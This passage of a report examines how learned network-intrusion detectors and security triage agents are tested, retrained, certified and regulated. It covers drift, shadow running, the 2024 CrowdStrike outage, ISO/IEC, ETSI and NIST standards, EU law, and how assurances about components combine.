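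Retraining may help only for a while. *DRIFT* (2026) examined three detectors of domain names that malware generates to contact its operators. The detectors missed a much larger share of these names as the gap between the training year and the test data grew, and even models trained on 2023 data degraded within one or two years.

### Deciding when to replace a model

Operators can look for drift without labels by comparing the inputs from two periods. A common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

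*D* = max |*F*_old(*x*) − *F*_new(*x*)|

*F*(*x*) is the share of flows in which a feature's value is at most *x*. If 20% of the hospital's flows lasted under a second last month and 45% do this week, *D* is at least 0.25.

A high drift score doesn't mean that a retrained model will do better. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) examined 250 drift alarms in streams built from public recordings. The correlation between the drift score and the later benefit of replacing the model was only 0.02. The old model's recent accuracy was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.57, and replacement tended to help more when accuracy had been lower. But measuring accuracy requires labels, which the drift score was supposed to make unnecessary.

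Those labels take a lot of work to collect. If a share π of flows is malicious, someone has to inspect about 1/π random flows to find one attack. With one malicious flow in 100,000, a balanced sample of 32 flows would take about 1.6 million inspections. In a simulation by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, searching among alerts first reduced the number of inspections by a factor of five to eight, which would still leave at least 200,000 in this example.

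A retrained model can also be worse than the one it replaces. When traffic had not drifted, replacing a model trained on 2,000 flows per class with one retrained on 512 per class lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on average. Replacements trained on 2,000 per class made almost no difference. In each of 13 replays of traffic in its original order, always replacing the model did at least as well as never replacing it. These experiments assume that no attacker tampers with the retraining data.

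### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, a new model scores live traffic alongside the old one, but its output goes only to a log. If the two models disagree on 100 of the hospital's 10 million daily flows, their false-positive rates differ by no more than about one in 100,000, even if all 100 are benign. The hospital learns this without labelling any flows, but it learns much less about recall, because only about 100 flows a day are malicious and the disagreements could include nearly every attack the old model catches.

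Analysts can investigate cases where the two models disagree, but not attacks that both miss. Few attacks will occur during the trial. The supercomputing centre had about one successful attack every four or five months. If a long shadow run included three and the new model caught them all, its true recall could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The hospital could pay a team to stage more attacks on its network, but the result would cover only the kinds of attack the team chose.

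A shadow model takes no action, so its first real decisions are still a risk. Operators can limit this risk by extending the model's authority gradually. Elastic, a security vendor, suggests that customers first have its triage agent add notes to alerts, then compare the notes with their analysts' decisions. The agent doesn't close alerts automatically unless the customer enables this. The comparison would be fairer if analysts saw the notes only after deciding.

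The hospital can audit a random sample of the alerts an agent closes. In the earlier example, the agent closed 9,904 alerts a day, four of them real. Checking a random 100 of the closed alerts each day, which takes about one analyst's shift, would find a real one roughly every 25 days. The same effort spent on unflagged flows would find almost nothing, because only one in 10 million is malicious.

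In a staged release, an update goes live on a small group of machines and spreads only if nothing goes wrong. This quickly exposes crashes and sudden increases in false alarms, and limits the damage they do. It is unlikely to expose a drop in recall, because the first group may go months without an attack.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product that runs on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, a faulty Falcon update made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained behavioural rules, which are separate from Falcon's learned models, so this was not an AI failure.

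The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule about how programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, a mismatch that passed five checks. This did no harm as long as every rule accepted any value in field 21, because the software then never tried to read that field.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
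|---|---|
| Automated tests with 12 fixed cases | Every test rule accepted any value in field 21 |
| Stress test | The test rule matched any possible value |
| Earlier updates on customers' computers | These rules also accepted any value in field 21 |
| Validator that examines each update | It assumed the software would supply 21 values |
| Microsoft's certification programme | It used the rule files current at the time of certification |

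On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. The software looked for a value that didn't exist, read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had not tested the new rules in the software that interprets them, and it did not release them in stages. It has since added both steps and a check on the number of fields, and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

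A learned detector could have a similar fault. A new model might expect 21 features from a sensor that computes 20, or expect the same 20 in a different order. The wrong order could be worse, because the model would return a plausible score instead of crashing. Vendors can catch both faults by running every new model with the sensor software that customers use, but not by testing it on a file of ready-made features. They also need checks that, unlike CrowdStrike's validator and rule definition, don't share an assumption. CrowdStrike shipped its learned models with full software releases, which it tested for longer than its rules. A vendor that updates models daily would have to fit the essential tests into much less time.

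### When a change voids a test result

The 19 July update changed the data that Falcon's software read, but not the software itself. A policy of retesting after every code change would therefore have allowed the update without retesting. A better policy would be to identify the conditions each test result depended on and check whether any of them has changed.

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that can stand |
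|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Recall, precision and false-positive rate | AUC, and the scores from which testers can recompute the rest |
| Retrained model | Detection scores, adversarial tests, proofs and certificates | Separate tests of the sensor |
| Sensor software | Results for the complete system | Proofs about the model, though real inputs may no longer match them |
| New exception to a rule | Recall for attacks that resemble the exempted activity | Recall for unrelated attacks |
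| Agent's model, prompt or tools | Tests of its investigations and actions | Separate tests of unchanged tools |
| The site's own traffic | Validation at that site | Verification on a fixed test set |

Small changes are easy to overlook. Analysts often add an exception to a rule that produces too many alerts, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate and persist. In the university study, Banstola and colleagues revised only the report layout in the agent's standard prompt. The median similarity between the agent's drafts and the analysts' final reports was 70% with the old prompt and 94% with the new one. The tickets also differed between the two prompts, so the layout may not explain the whole difference, but a change in presentation could affect how readily analysts accept a wrong verdict.

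A model that changes every day cannot go through months of testing after each change. A workable compromise is to run a short set of tests on each update, including recorded attacks replayed through the real sensor, and to set in advance how much disagreement in shadow running would require a full retest. Each update should be compared with the last fully tested version, because small differences can add up. If each of 30 daily updates differs from the one before on 0.01% of flows, the thirtieth could differ from the tested version on 0.3%, or 30,000 of the hospital's flows a day.

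## Standards, certification and law

A vendor can decide which model updates to retest, but a hospital can compare two vendors' decisions only if both follow the same rules. Several bodies are writing rules for testing AI, in documents that differ in formal status. A technical report only provides information. A technical specification covers a subject that is still developing and can contain requirements, marked by the word "shall". A full standard goes through wider approval. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The main documents available in December 2026 apply to AI in general and do not prescribe a specific test for a detector of network attacks.

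### ISO/IEC's specification for testing AI

In November 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a general specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2). It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI. Testers must follow the process in that series, document their work in its format, and decide how to treat each risk that testing can address.

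The specification defines risk as the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity. At the hospital, a tester would list what could go wrong, such as mislabelled training data or a new scanner that triggers false alarms. The tester would then rank the risks and choose tests for them at one or more of six levels. Four levels are common to all software, and ISO/IEC adds two for AI, data quality testing and model testing. The table shows how the levels could apply to the hospital's detector.

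| Test level | Possible test at the hospital | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Run the code that computes each feature | A wrong average packet size |
| Data quality | Compare labels with known attack times | Ordinary DNS lookups labelled as attacks |
| Model | Run the classifier on campaigns absent from training | Failure on new attack tools |
| Integration | Connect the real sensor to the classifier | A model that expects 21 features from a sensor that computes 20 |
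| System | Send traffic through the sensor, the model and the blocking mechanism | Packets lost under heavy load |
| Acceptance | Let analysts work with the alerts for a month | More alerts than they can check |

If a product contains several models, the tester runs the data quality and model tests on each one. ISO/IEC also calls it essential to repeat the original model tests periodically after release. But much depends on the tester's judgement of risk, and the specification allows an organisation to accept some risks without testing, so a vendor could follow the process carefully and still test little that matters to the hospital.

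The ISO/IEC definition of test data, which requires it to be "disjoint from training data", is also too loose for network data. A random split of flows meets that definition but still allows the leakage described earlier, so a standard for traffic detectors would have to keep all flows from the same campaign in either the training set or the test set.

The word "validation" also causes confusion. ISO/IEC uses it in the usual sense of checking that a system is fit for its intended use, but it also follows machine learning custom in defining "validation data" as the data developers use to choose between candidate models. A vendor that says it validated a detector on 100,000 flows could mean either.

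### The draft on proof, simulation and evaluation

The next part of the series, 42119-3, covers verification and validation by means other than testing. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), national bodies voted on a final draft between July and September 2025, and the draft went back to its committee in October. A second version entered the approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2026). It was still on sale as a final draft in August. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by SGS, which sells testing services, lists two further parts as under development in January. One covers red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and the other covers text-generating systems. Both would be relevant to language-model agents.

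The 2025 draft describes three approaches. Formal methods include the kind of proof that Marabou produces. Simulation is mainly about systems that control physical machines, such as self-driving cars, so it is a poor match for simulated computer networks like CybORG. Evaluation includes benchmarks and statistical measures, and an annex deals with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts flows into groups with similar scores and calculates

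ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |*a*_b − *c*_b|

where *n*_b is the number of flows in group *b*, *N* is the total, *c*_b is the group's average score and *a*_b is the share of its flows that are attacks. An ECE of zero means that 93% of flows with a score of 0.93 are attacks.

For network detectors, this result depends heavily on the base rate. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a recording in which a quarter of the flows are malicious, a score of 0.93 means the odds that a flow is an attack are about 13 to 1, which is 40 times the odds before scoring. If only one flow in 100,000 is malicious, and scores within the malicious and benign classes are distributed as before, the same score means a probability of about 0.04%. A certificate of good calibration would therefore mislead the hospital unless the tester recalculated the probabilities for a realistic attack rate.

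### ETSI's report and the UK security code

ETSI published TR 103 910, *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems*, in 2025. It describes what testers can examine in a machine-learning system, which quality criteria they can apply, and at which stage of the system's life cycle. It covers supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, the methods usually used to build traffic classifiers, anomaly detectors and defensive agents trained in simulators. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements for vendors. The same is true of TR 104 066, ETSI's catalogue of adversarial techniques.

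The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is closer to a list of duties, with 13 principles on protecting AI from attacks such as poisoned training data. These apply to a learned detector because attackers can target the detector itself. Under the ninth principle, developers have to test every model and system before release. Operators also have to test before deployment, with the developer's help, so the hospital couldn't rely entirely on its vendor. The code recommends using independent security testers and that developers share their findings with operators.

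Under the eleventh principle, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again. The rule is sensible, but the vendor has to judge what counts as major, and a series of small updates might never trigger the full tests.

ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced the successor, EN 304 223, which is a full European standard. National standards bodies in Europe must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but companies may choose whether to follow it. All three documents are about protecting AI from attack. Their principles set no required detection rate, so a detector could meet every principle and still miss most intrusions.

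### NIST's outline

In March 2025, NIST began a project to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that private committees can then develop. NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST intends to send the finished text to the US committee for AI standards, which may propose it to ISO and IEC. By the end of July 2026, NIST had published only the outline of the TEVV draft. Its other zero draft, on documentation, reached a full public draft that month.

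The outline prescribes no test methods because NIST considers the field too changeable. Its main contribution so far is a set of definitions, which conflict with those in the ISO/IEC draft. NIST uses "evaluation" as the umbrella term for verification and validation, which have different goals, and treats testing as one of many ways to carry out an evaluation. In draft 42119-3, "V&V analysis" consists of evaluation, formal methods and simulation, and testing is separate from all three. If NIST's text reaches the same ISO/IEC committee, its members will have to reconcile the two sets of definitions.

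The outline is more specific about reports. They should explain what the evaluators could and couldn't measure, how uncertain the results are, how far they generalise, why the evaluators made their choices, and how the results may become less applicable over time. Many of the published experiments discussed earlier would look less impressive if they had been reported this way.

NIST also describes how an organisation can measure the wrong thing. If it wants to evaluate a system's security but examines only the model, it will miss weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure. In network defence, that infrastructure includes the sensor that determines which data the model receives.

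Two other NIST drafts concern AI and security more directly. The National Law Review describes a preliminary *Cyber AI Profile* from December 2025, which guides organisations on AI's risks and opportunities for cybersecurity. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. Shared terms for these would help testers state their assumptions in the adversarial tests described earlier, although a taxonomy doesn't define which attacks a product must withstand.

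### Four stages applied to one detector

NIST's draft AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), offers a method for designing an assessment. NIST published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An organisation using the method builds a "TEVV-Athlon", in which "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) names the method's four stages. The hospital could apply them to its traffic classifier as follows.

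**Articulate and organise.** The hospital states what it needs to know, which is whether the detector flags nine in ten thefts of more than 10 megabytes and raises no more than 50 false alerts a day, the most its analysts can check. It also records who will use the answer, in this case the manager who decides whether to switch the detector on.

**Define and construct.** The hospital turns these aims into measurements. Its Blocks could be recall on thefts, false alerts per day and the time from the first packet to the alert. One Event could be a series of thefts staged by hired testers, and another could be two weeks of shadow running on live traffic. The Tools might include a program that generates the thefts and a log of every alert.

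Suppose the testers stage 60 thefts and the detector flags 57, a recall of 95%. During the shadow run, it raises 30 false alerts on most days but 130 on each of two nights with large backups, an average of 44 a day.

Both averages meet the hospital's targets, but the evidence is too weak to show that the detector meets either one. With three misses, the testers would have needed at least 76 staged thefts to be 95% confident that true recall is 90% or more. Alerts on backup nights also far exceeded the daily limit. The hospital should stage more thefts and find out why backups cause alerts before it relies on the detector.

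Marks, a consultant on technology risk, suggests four questions for this last stage, including why the organisation chose its measurements and what it didn't test. At the hospital, asking what wasn't tested might reveal that every staged theft happened within an hour, so the evidence wouldn't cover an intruder who sent the same data over three weeks. The method gives evaluators a good opportunity to notice this gap, but doesn't ensure that they will.

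### Tailored tests and fixed tests

A law office could follow the same four stages with different thefts, traffic and limits. Its results might be just as useful to it, but nobody could compare them with the hospital's. The main disagreement about NIST's approach concerns this lack of comparability. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", but a buyer choosing between two products needs results from the same test for both.

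Evidence on network detectors strongly supports tailoring. In Campos's tests with held-out campaigns, XGBoost beat the random forest on CIC-IDS2017 but lost to it on CIC-IDS2018, so a buyer who relied on one recording could choose the worse model for the other network. Marks adds an argument from Goodhart's law, which NIST's draft also discusses: a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Vendors who know the test can tune their products to it, as golden samples show.

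But tailoring also lets an evaluator choose an easy test. A vendor that designs its own assessment can select the attacks its product handles best and describe the selection as suited to its customers. A fixed test with secret attacks makes this harder. It also spares small organisations the work of testing products themselves. The hospital in the example had to hire attackers, run a detector in shadow mode for two weeks and interpret the statistics, and many hospitals couldn't afford to do that for every product they considered.

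NIST uses fixed tests elsewhere. In July 2026 it started a programme in which developers submit models for testing on data they can't see, so the models have little chance to learn it. NIST supplies common data, metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). The first three tasks on its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page involve images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add more tasks, and a set of unpublished network recordings would suit the programme well, although the set would need traffic from more than one site.

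#### What commenters told NIST

Most of the comments relevant to this disagreement responded to the 2025 outline, not to AI 200-2. TechNet (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, supported a flexible framework but also asked for a standard library of mathematically defined metrics, from which organisations would choose according to their needs. The library would prevent two vendors from calculating recall differently, but it wouldn't make their results comparable if one reported recall and the other AUC, or if they used different traffic. TechNet also wanted a common scale for the severity of faults, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws.

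Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, made eight recommendations for the US Chamber of Commerce, including making adversarial evaluation central, monitoring systems after release and checking where models come from. All eight also appear in TechNet's letter of the same date, so the two letters are weak evidence that the groups reached the same view independently.

Hugging Face (2025), which hosts public AI models, was more concerned with the quality of fixed tests. It argued that benchmarks are useful for comparing models but become misleading when their questions leak into training data or when most models score near the maximum. It cited an analysis that found about 3% of benchmark questions directly in public sources and a 15% drop in performance once that leakage was removed. It asked NIST to recommend regular checks for leakage and criteria for retiring old tests. Leakage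 and near-maximum scores are also known problems with CIC-IDS2017.

In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to separate testing during development and deployment from testing for conformity assessment, a formal check that a product meets a standard or legal requirement. It also argued that test requirements are easier to write for a narrow classifier than for a general-purpose model, because the classifier's inputs and outputs are tightly limited. By that reasoning, a fixed test is more practical for a traffic classifier than for an agent that can search any log. The Forum's example of a narrow model was a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, which it said could not be formally verified. However, Flood and colleagues verified rules for small traffic detectors, so formal verification is possible for at least some narrow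 models.

NIST has a separate draft for agents, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026. One response, *NIST benchmark reliability*, by scholars at Princeton, used more than 500 benchmark runs on 14 models. It reports preliminary results consistent with accounts from the field that agents' benchmark scores don't match their performance in use. A fixed benchmark would therefore be less reliable for deciding whether to trust an agent than for comparing two classifiers.

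The two positions conflict less if each type of test serves a different purpose. An outside laboratory could verify every product with the same fixed test, and each site could then validate its chosen product on its own traffic. The hospital would need to build only the second test, and only for the few products that did well in the first.

US law has long required operational testing of defence programmes under realistic conditions with typical users. A Defense Department manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers this testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual binds the department's programmes but does not bind firms that sell the same product to other customers, such as hospitals.

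### Firewalls under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will apply to makers of software and connected hardware sold in the EU. The conformity assessment it requires depends on the type of product. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, by the law firm CMS, lists firewalls and intrusion detection and prevention systems in Class II of the Act's "important" products. Makers of Class I products may assess their own products if they apply a suitable harmonised standard (one the EU recognises as a way to show compliance with a law), common specification or certification scheme. Makers of Class II products generally need an outside body to do the assessment, even if they follow a harmonised standard.

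Article 32 gives makers of Class II products three ways to show compliance. An outside body can examine a sample of the product or audit the maker's whole quality system, or the maker can obtain a suitable European cybersecurity certificate where one is available. Makers of open-source products can assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

A product's class depends on its core function, so the same AI could be assessed differently in different products. The Act places SIEM systems, which collect and search security logs, in Class I. A triage agent could therefore face an outside assessment as part of an intrusion detection system, but self-assessment as part of a SIEM. If a company sold it separately, it might belong to neither class. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives technical descriptions of the categories. The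 regulation took effect on 21 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories*.

The Act applies in steps. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect their products' security. Digital Watch's *Cyber Resilience Act signals a major shift in EU product security* notes that products sold after 11 December 2027 must also meet the Act's product requirements. The hospital can therefore still buy a firewall that has not been through this assessment.

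The assessment will examine how secure the firewall itself is. The Act's first annex requires, among other things, secure default settings, security updates, protection of stored data and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale, but it sets no minimum for the share of attacks a product must detect. Harmonised standards for each product type turn these requirements into detailed checks. The requirements apply to a learned model as they do to other software, so a product standard can implement them in full without setting a recall or false-positive rate for the model.

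The Act bans known exploitable vulnerabilities, but it is unclear how the ban applies to inputs that evade a learned detector. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A classifier that accepts malicious traffic when an attacker pads the packets seems to have such a weakness. Adversarial tests have found evasions for many learned detectors, so a strict reading could keep useful products off the market, but a loose reading would let a vendor sell a detector with a known, easy evasion. A product standard could resolve this by specifying which attacker the detector has to withstand.

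A change to a product after sale can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as one that affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. Retraining a model on newer traffic for the same purpose would probably not qualify, even if its recall fell by half, because recall isn't among those requirements. An update that gives a detection system authority to disconnect computers would be more likely to qualify.

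### Certifying a model that changes

Many governments ask for Common Criteria certificates when they buy security products. Under this international scheme, based on the standard ISO/IEC 15408, a vendor lists its product's security functions in a document called a security target. An accredited laboratory then tests one version of the product, in a stated configuration, against that list. The EU's version of the scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025.

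Governments and industry groups write protection profiles, which are shared lists of requirements for a type of product, to make certificates comparable. A US module for intrusion prevention systems includes anomaly detection. An administrator defines normal or unusual traffic by properties such as throughput, time of day or frequency, and the laboratory checks that the product reacts as configured. This test works for rules written by a person, but for a model that learns what is normal, it confirms that alerts and blocking function and doesn't measure how many attacks the model would catch.

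A certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory examined. When the product changes, the vendor analyses the effect on its security functions. If the effect is minor, the certification body can extend the certificate to the new version without a full evaluation. If it is major, the laboratory must re-evaluate the product, though it can reuse earlier results that still apply. If a new evaluation took three months and the vendor retrained every week, customers would be running a model about 13 versions newer than the certified one.

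Whether retraining counts as a major change depends on what the vendor claimed in the security target. If the vendor claimed only that the product loads a digitally signed model and raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold, a new model affects neither function, so the change could pass as minor. If the vendor also claimed a recall of 95%, every retraining would put that claim in doubt. Vendors who update often therefore have a reason to claim as little as possible about their models, and buyers get certificates that are easy to maintain but contain little information about detection.

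In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. NIST said the proof supports a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems. A certificate for a frozen version fits poorly with that model. An alternative is to certify the update process. EUCC already has rules for assessing how a vendor issues patches. A laboratory could similarly check that the vendor runs a fixed set of tests on each new model, keeps the test data away from the developers, and withholds any model that falls below a stated recall or exceeds a stated false-positive rate. The certificate would then cover later models as long as the vendor followed the process, which the laboratory could confirm by occasionally repeating the tests.

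Common Criteria also has rules for products composed of certified parts, but their use for AI is a separate question.

### Recital 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires performance testing only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires makers to test these systems before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and makers must declare the accuracy in the instructions. For a traffic detector, these duties would come closer to legally requiring measured recall than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act.

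Most detectors are not subject to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under Recital 55, safety components directly protect physical infrastructure or people's health and safety, as water-pressure monitors do, and components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify. A model used only to detect intruders on a water company's network is therefore not high-risk on this ground, even though a missed intruder could contaminate the supply.

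The word "solely" limits the exclusion. If the same model also monitored the pumps and stopped one when its pressure rose too high, it would have a second purpose and could count as a safety component. An agent that disconnects computers is harder to classify, because its purpose may be entirely cybersecurity, yet it could stop the water supply by disconnecting the wrong controller. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers health or property, which supports classifying the agent as high-risk, while the recital supports excluding it. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but are not binding, so a court could give more weight to the definition.

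Recital 55 of the AI Act excludes most AI used in network security from the assessment that would examine its accuracy. There are reasons for this, since security products need frequent updates and a long assessment could leave customers exposed to new attacks. The Cyber Resilience Act already covers many of these products, but it examines whether a firewall is secure and doesn't test how well it detects attacks. As a result, neither law examines the accuracy of most such AI.

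A detector can still be high-risk under another entry in the Act's list, which covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. This entry might cover a system that scores staff as possible malicious insiders. Recital 55 does not exempt such a system, because the recital deals only with critical infrastructure. The entry probably does not cover a hospital's ordinary traffic classifier, which assesses connections rather than employees.

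The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on these listed uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Neither date affects a detector that isn't high-risk.

The table gives the position of each document in December 2026.

| Document | Status | Binding? | What it tests or covers | Specific to network traffic? |
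|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | No | Data, models and complete AI systems, according to risk | No, general |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Draft; second version from February 2026 | No | Verification and validation by proof, simulation and evaluation | No, general |
| NIST TEVV zero draft | Outline from 2025 | No | How to plan and report an evaluation | No, general |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft; comments closed 6 October 2026 | No | Whatever the organisation decides it needs to know | No, general |
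| ETSI TR 103 910 | Published 2025 | No | Test methods for machine-learning systems | No, general |
| UK AI security code | Published January 2025 | No | Protection of AI against attack | No, general |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Published April 2025; EN 304 223 followed | No | Protection of AI against attack | No, general |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Announced January 2026 | No | Protection of AI against attack | No, general |
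| DoDM 5000.101 | Issued December 2024 | On US defence programmes | AI-enabled systems in realistic use | No, general |
| Cyber Resilience Act | In force; product rules apply from 11 December 2027 | Yes, for products sold in the EU | The product's own security | Names firewalls and intrusion detection, but sets no detection rate |
| Common Criteria | In use; EUCC since February 2025 | Only where a law or buyer requires it | The vendor's claims about one version | Yes, in profiles for firewalls and intrusion prevention |
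| EU AI Act | In force, with duties starting in stages | Yes | Accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | Recital 55 excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from "safety components" |

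## Whether assurances about components add up

A hospital's network defence usually contains parts from several makers, such as a sensor, a learned detector, a triage agent and a firewall that enforces blocks. If each of four makers released one update a month, and a test of the whole defence took two weeks, testing a year's updates would take 96 weeks. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) describes the same problem in engineering, where even a tiny change to one component can mean restarting verification from scratch. With composable assurance, each maker would supply assurance about its own part, and stated rules would combine these into assurance about the whole defence. An update would then require new evidence about only the part that changed.

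### Contracts between components

The best-known rules use assume-guarantee contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees and what must be true of its inputs and surroundings for the guarantee to hold. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the simplest rule, which removes the need to analyse the whole system at once. If component *M*₁ has property *P* whenever assumption *A* holds, and the rest of the system, *M*₂, always makes *A* true, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ together have property *P*.

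At the hospital, with 10 million flows a day of which 100 are malicious, the contracts might look like this.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The sensor supplies complete flow records, and traffic resembles the test traffic | Flags at least 95% of attacks and raises at most 10,000 false alerts a day |
| Triage agent | At most 10,100 alerts arrive a day, and the logs are searchable | Passes on at least 95% of real alerts and at most five false ones a day |
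| Automatic block | At most five orders a day are wrong | Carries out every order within ten seconds |

The detector can raise at most 10,100 alerts, 10,000 false and 100 real, so its guarantee satisfies the agent's assumption about volume. The agent's guarantee satisfies the block's assumption. A new detector that met the same contract could replace the old one without retesting the agent or the block. A detector with 99% recall and 12,000 false alerts would require a retest, even if its maker advertised it as an improvement.

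Păsăreanu and colleagues say that finding suitable assumptions is usually difficult manual work. For example, the table's assumption that "traffic resembles the test traffic" is easy to write, but nobody can check it until someone defines "resembles".

### One component after another

Suppose a laboratory tests the detector and the agent on the same attacks. The detector flags 95% of them. The agent receives an alert for every attack, including those the detector missed, and recognises 95%. If both fail on the same attacks, the chain of detector and agent catches 95%. If they fail on entirely different attacks, it catches 90%. If their errors are independent, it catches 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%.

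The laboratory can remove this uncertainty by testing the agent only on alerts that the detector actually raised. If the agent keeps 95% of those, the chain catches exactly 90.25% of attacks, whether or not the components' errors are related. But that result applies only to this pair. If the hospital installs another detector that also flags 95% of attacks, the 5% it misses might all be attacks that the agent would recognise. The earlier test showed only that the agent recognises 90.25% of all attacks, so the new chain could catch as few as 85.25%, even though each component still has its 95% certificate.

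Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, prove a rule for combining such figures. If the first stage fails with probability at most ε, the second with probability at most ε′, and the first stage's guarantee implies the second's assumption, then the probability that either fails is at most

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′)

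If each stage has an error bound of 5%, the combined bound is 9.75%. The rule doesn't require the errors to be independent, because the second stage's bound must hold for every mix of inputs that satisfies the assumption. An average over one test set is much weaker evidence than such a bound.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) proposes a cautious weakest-link rule for evidence in series, under which a chain's evidence is no stronger than that of its weakest part. The rule is sensible for grading evidence but shouldn't be applied to detection rates, because the weakest link's rate, 95% here, is the highest rate the chain could achieve.

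### Two detectors side by side

A hospital might instead run two detectors on the same traffic and raise an alert if either flags a flow. If each misses 5% of malicious flows, the pair misses between 0% and 5%, depending on how often both miss the same flow. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.25%. With 100 malicious flows a day, that averages one missed flow every four days, compared with five a day if both detectors always miss the same flows.

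Independence is a poor assumption. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, review research on running several versions of a program in parallel, and conclude that independent failures are not a tenable assumption and that the real dependence is hard to measure. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini apply this work to intrusion detection. They write θ_A(*x*) for the probability that detector A misses a particular attack *x*, and *Q*_A for the average of θ_A over all attacks. For detectors A and B,

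P(both miss) = *Q*_A × *Q*_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose two detectors catch every attack except thefts spread over several weeks, which make up 10% of attacks. Each detector misses half of these thefts, or 5% of all attacks. If their errors were independent across all attacks, both would miss 0.25% of attacks. But even if their errors are independent on any given slow theft, both miss a quarter of these thefts, or 2.5% of all attacks, which is ten times as many. If the second detector were instead weak against a different kind of attack, the pair might miss nothing.

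An attacker who can buy or rent both products can test attacks until one gets past both, then use only that kind. In the example, an attacker who sends only slow thefts gets a quarter of them through, 100 times the figure that assumes the detectors fail independently, although neither detector has changed. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors by type of attack, and point out that attackers control the mix. They also give a cautious upper limit, which is the better detector's miss rate for each type, averaged over the types. A hospital that can't predict the mix could instead use the limit for the worst type, which is 50% here.

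Learned detectors may be especially likely to share weaknesses, because many developers train them on the same few public recordings. Li's attacks through a substitute model depended on this kind of similarity.

Algaith, Elia and colleagues measured the dependence directly in *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017). They ran nine configurations of four detectors against automated SQL injection attacks on three web applications. The table covers 136 successful attacks on one application, using counts from a longer technical report of the same name by Algaith (2017). ACD looks for unusual combinations of characters in web requests, and the number after its name is its threshold. Scalp searches web-server logs for signatures, and Snort searches network traffic for them.

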